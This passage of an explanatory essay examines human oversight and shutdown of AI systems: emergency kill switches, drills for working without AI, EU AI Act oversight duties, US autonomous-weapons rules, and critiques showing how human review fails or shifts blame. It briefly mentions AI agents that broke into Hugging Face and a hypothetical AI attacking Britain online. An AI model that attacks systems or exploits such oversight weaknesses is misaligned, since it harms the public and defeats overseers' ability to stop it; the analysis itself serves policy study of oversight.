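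The two sides are partly talking about different emergencies. If the dangerous system runs in a British data centre, a British order can stop it, and the government's objection doesn't apply. If a British hospital or power company relies on a foreign model that has gone wrong, cutting the connection would protect that service. If an AI system in another country attacks Britain over the internet, turning off British data centres would mostly add to the damage. The government is right about this last case, which may be the most frightening, but a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't cover every accident. Reynolds's point about access is harder to answer, because companies might keep their newest models out of a country that could switch them off, and no one yet knows how many would.

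### Carrying on without the system

The exercises in Sobel's amendment would test whether a data centre can receive a shutdown order and carry it out, but not whether people could manage without the system afterwards. An official who fears that hospitals can't work without it will hesitate to turn it off.

On May 14, 2021, Ireland's public health service discovered that criminals were encrypting its files and shut down all its computer systems to stop the attack from spreading. That was probably the right decision, but hospitals had to go back to pen and paper, cancel many appointments and interrupt some patients' radiotherapy. The service needed about four months to restore everything. The accounting firm PwC reviewed the incident and found that the service had not prepared properly for losing so many systems for so long.

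Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had some advantages when a similar attack hit it in March 2019. It isolated its plants, and many switched to manual operation with printed orders. Some older workers remembered how to run the machines manually, and a few retired employees came back to help. Even so, one large division ran at only about half capacity in the first days. The company could also hardly count on its retired workers being available ten years later.

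If staff can work without a system, a needless stop does less harm, so it makes sense to stop at a lower chance of danger. Suppose again that a missed danger causes 1,000 units of harm. If staff can carry on by hand and a needless stop causes only 10 units, the company should stop once the chance of danger reaches about 1 percent. If they can't, and a needless stop causes 100 units, it should wait until the chance reaches about 9 percent. Training people to do the work themselves therefore makes a kill switch more useful.

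A company could find out where it stands by turning the system off on purpose. A hospital that uses AI to sort scans by urgency might do without it on one ward for a day, with senior doctors ready to step in. It would measure:

- how long staff take to get the work under safe control after the system goes off;
- how much they get done, as a share of the usual amount, and how long they can keep that up;
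- how many mistakes they make, and how serious these are, compared with an ordinary day;
- which tasks nobody can do at all, perhaps because the only copy of a list was in the system.

The date and shift of a drill should be unannounced, since a hospital that knows them will put its best people on duty. One good day is also weak evidence of how staff will perform on the third day, when they are tired and the backlog has grown, so some drills should run for longer. The hospital should repeat drills as staff change. Even a good result from last year may already be out of date, since the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI had been using it for only about three months.

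## What the law asks of human overseers, and who takes the blame

Some people want a human in charge of a dangerous system, even one who does little to make it safer, so that someone is accountable for what the system does. Many lawmakers agree, and both European and American rules require people to oversee certain AI systems. Critics say such rules can leave the public no safer and put the blame on the operator.

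### The EU AI Act

The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, which uses it. The Act defines "operator" as an organisation in the supply chain rather than the employee at the screen, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

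Article 14 is about what the provider builds. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
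- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent, trained people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border agencies, which are among the most likely users.

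The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

The Act therefore requires both a means of stopping the system and a trained person with the authority to use it. That authority would have helped the platform managers who kept producing during the Piper Alpha fire while they waited for orders from shore. But the two articles don't specify how many mistakes an overseer must catch, how much time they should have, or how often they should practise. Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias, and awareness alone did little in most of the experiments on training.

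Article 4 covers AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, and it applies well beyond high-risk systems. It originally required companies to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the law's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every company and particularly burdened small ones.

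The same law delayed the rules on high-risk systems:

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | February 2, 2025 | In force, with the weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

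A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. A private employer that buys hiring software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the oversight features in Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay gives companies time to apply technical standards, many of which are unfinished. When *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* appeared in 2025, standards bodies were still working out how to test compliance with the oversight rules. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists and that the overseer has a certificate, but someone has to plant wrong outputs to find out whether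 the overseer would notice them.

### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the main rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

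Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. That doesn't necessarily mean a human in the loop. A commander might exercise judgement before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The directive also requires:

- training and tactics for each system;
- controls that trained operators can readily understand, including which actions are theirs and which are the system's;
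- clear procedures for turning functions on and off;
- attacks that stay within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues.

The last requirement is close to stop by default, since the weapon has to halt or ask without anyone noticing a problem first.

Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against very fast or massed attacks. The Patriot missile system did much the same job in 2003, when its crews failed to stop it from shooting down two allied aircraft. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the agents that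 broke into Hugging Face.

In a memorandum on June 5, 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision. The memorandum also orders the military to adopt AI faster and reverses several earlier oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate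 human responsibility’*.

The 90 days ended in early September. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists January 2023 as the date of the latest version, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new one.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement as covering major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. In 2024, the White House did publish a narrower commitment by President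 Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The word "involved" could describe someone who approves each strike, someone who watches and can step in, or someone who drew up the target list a month earlier. People were involved in both of Patriot's mistaken attacks. A more useful agreement would specify which decisions need a person and how much time and information that person must have. The two countries would still struggle to check each other's compliance, because a military may be able to switch a weapon from human approval to automatic fire just by changing a software setting.

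### Why a person should answer for the decision

One argument for keeping a person in charge is that some decisions need moral judgement about a particular case. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a shot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers. The soldier was a lawful target, but Orwell couldn't bring himself to fire. A machine programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have had no reason to hold back. Ramos (2026), who served in an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, also makes a case for human judgement over force in *We Shot the Wrong People*, though as his title suggests, people get these decisions wrong too. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, since they don't need to shoot to protect themselves and don't act from fear or revenge.

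Consent is another reason. A patient agrees to surgery expecting a surgeon to make the decisions and be able to explain them. A hospital that hands those decisions to a program without telling the patient has changed what the patient agreed to. But a patient who knows the facts might prefer an accurate program to a tired doctor. Consent therefore requires honesty about who or what is deciding, but a human decision-maker only if the patient wants one.

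The third argument is that somebody has to answer for harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns to behave in ways its makers couldn't predict. Blaming the makers seems unfair, and punishing the machine is pointless. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007, arguing that a war can't be fought justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. If a person makes the decision, victims have someone to question, sue or prosecute, and that person has a reason to be careful.

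Moral judgement about a particular case requires someone who sees the case before the system acts, but someone else can answer for harm. A court can hold a company director or a military commander responsible for using a badly tested system. Such people usually have far more control over whether the system is safe than an operator who has a few seconds to press a button.

### Ben Green's critique

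The best-known critique of oversight rules comes from Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. In 2022, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found three main approaches. He objected to each of them:

1. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine. An agency can get around this by having an official approve every output without really reviewing it.
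2. Some stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm. But people often depart from it in the wrong cases. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.
3. Some require human involvement to be "meaningful", usually with the help of training or explanations. Green found little evidence that these make people reliable overseers.

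He concluded that the policies not only fail to help but also do harm. An agency can defend an algorithm too flawed to use alone by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency and the software company then appear to be acting responsibly, while the public gets little protection. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court required written warnings about the scores and relied on judges to weigh the scores properly, although the program's maker kept its scoring method secret.

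Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. Officials then review every claim, correcting 30 of the mistakes but overturning 40 correct decisions. The agency can truthfully say that a person reviewed every claim, but it now has 110 wrong decisions instead of 100.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until they approved. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the same approach for the EU. In the benefits example, the agency would have to test its officials on claims with known answers. It would find the 110 errors before they harmed any claimant, and would have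 to improve the review or abandon the plan.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it treats human oversight as one safeguard among several, not as an excuse for a bad system. Providers must also meet requirements on accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain. But the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to measure how well oversight works, so Green's objection still has force. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a specialist who complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

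Removing people can also do great harm. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, the government largely stopped having staff check welfare recipients' incomes with employers. It relied instead on a crude automated calculation, and wrongly claimed debts from more than 400,000 people. Green's proposal would probably have caught this, because it would have required the government to justify the calculation before using it.

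His standard is harder to apply to rare events. A benefits agency can test its staff on hundreds of claims in a week, but an early-warning officer may never see a real attack. The evidence would then have to come from simulators, where people tend to be more alert. Public review is also difficult for weapons, since a military won't publish how its operators can be fooled.

### The moral crumple zone

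The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for what an automated system does often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In the automated systems Elish describes, the human takes the damage and the technology is protected.

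Elish describes how automation takes over most of the control while the law and the public still think of the operator as being in charge. When something goes wrong, the operator's mistake is easy to see, but the design decisions that led to it were made years earlier by many people. If everyone accepts "human error" as the explanation, the manufacturer has less reason to change the design. Two of her cases are Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where much of the early blame went to crews whose instruments had misled them.

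In Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver of Uber's test car with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge". He also describes social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

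Htin, a lawyer, analyses the problem with a formula that American courts sometimes use to decide whether someone was negligent. A person or company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose a camera that alerts distracted test drivers costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million accident by one percentage point. P × L is $100,000, so a company that doesn't fit the camera is negligent. But no affordable precaution lets a driver watch a nearly perfect car for eight hours a day without a lapse. Htin makes the same point about doctors who have to verify an AI tool that finds patterns no human can see. The burden on them is effectively infinite, so a rule that holds them responsible requires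 something they can't do.

He would put more of the duty on companies. Those that use AI would have to train staff for the system's failures and design the work around human limits, for example by having a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the law would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk standard. That exception could bring back the problem Green describes, because a developer might have all the right paperwork and still sell a system that nobody can supervise.

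A fair objection to Elish is that operators are sometimes partly to blame, as the Tempe driver was for watching television at the wheel. If operators never faced consequences, some would take less care. But the driver's fault doesn't excuse Uber for switching off the car's own emergency braking. Blame should depend on what each party knew and could have done, and usually more than one party deserves some.

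The AI Act avoids part of this problem by placing its duties on companies rather than on individual overseers. But a company could still use Article 26 against an overseer in a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing, by arguing that it appointed someone with training and authority, as the law required, and that the employee failed. Lawmakers could weaken that defence by requiring the company to show that the overseer also had enough time and information to prevent the harm.

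### Loosening review in stages

A regulator could apply part of Green's approach by loosening human review only as a system builds up a record. Suppose a state lets a company's AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

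If the first 100 prescriptions were all suitable, the true rate of unsuitable ones could still be as high as about 3 percent. If the first 500 were all suitable, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, which may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

Checking a weekly sample catches faults more slowly. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and an update introduces a fault that affects one prescription in a hundred. The sample would include a faulty prescription in only about 18 percent of weeks. On average, the fault would go unnoticed for five or six weeks and affect about 11 patients, even if the physician recognised it immediately on seeing it. It would make sense for the physician to go back to approving every prescription whenever the company changes the model.

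The thresholds are also set as numbers of patients rather than error rates, and the record mostly concerns the AI system. A hundred approvals without a correction could mean that the system made no mistakes or that the physician had stopped reading carefully. Planting some unsuitable prescriptions would show which, and would provide the evidence about the overseer that Green wants before anyone relies on human review.
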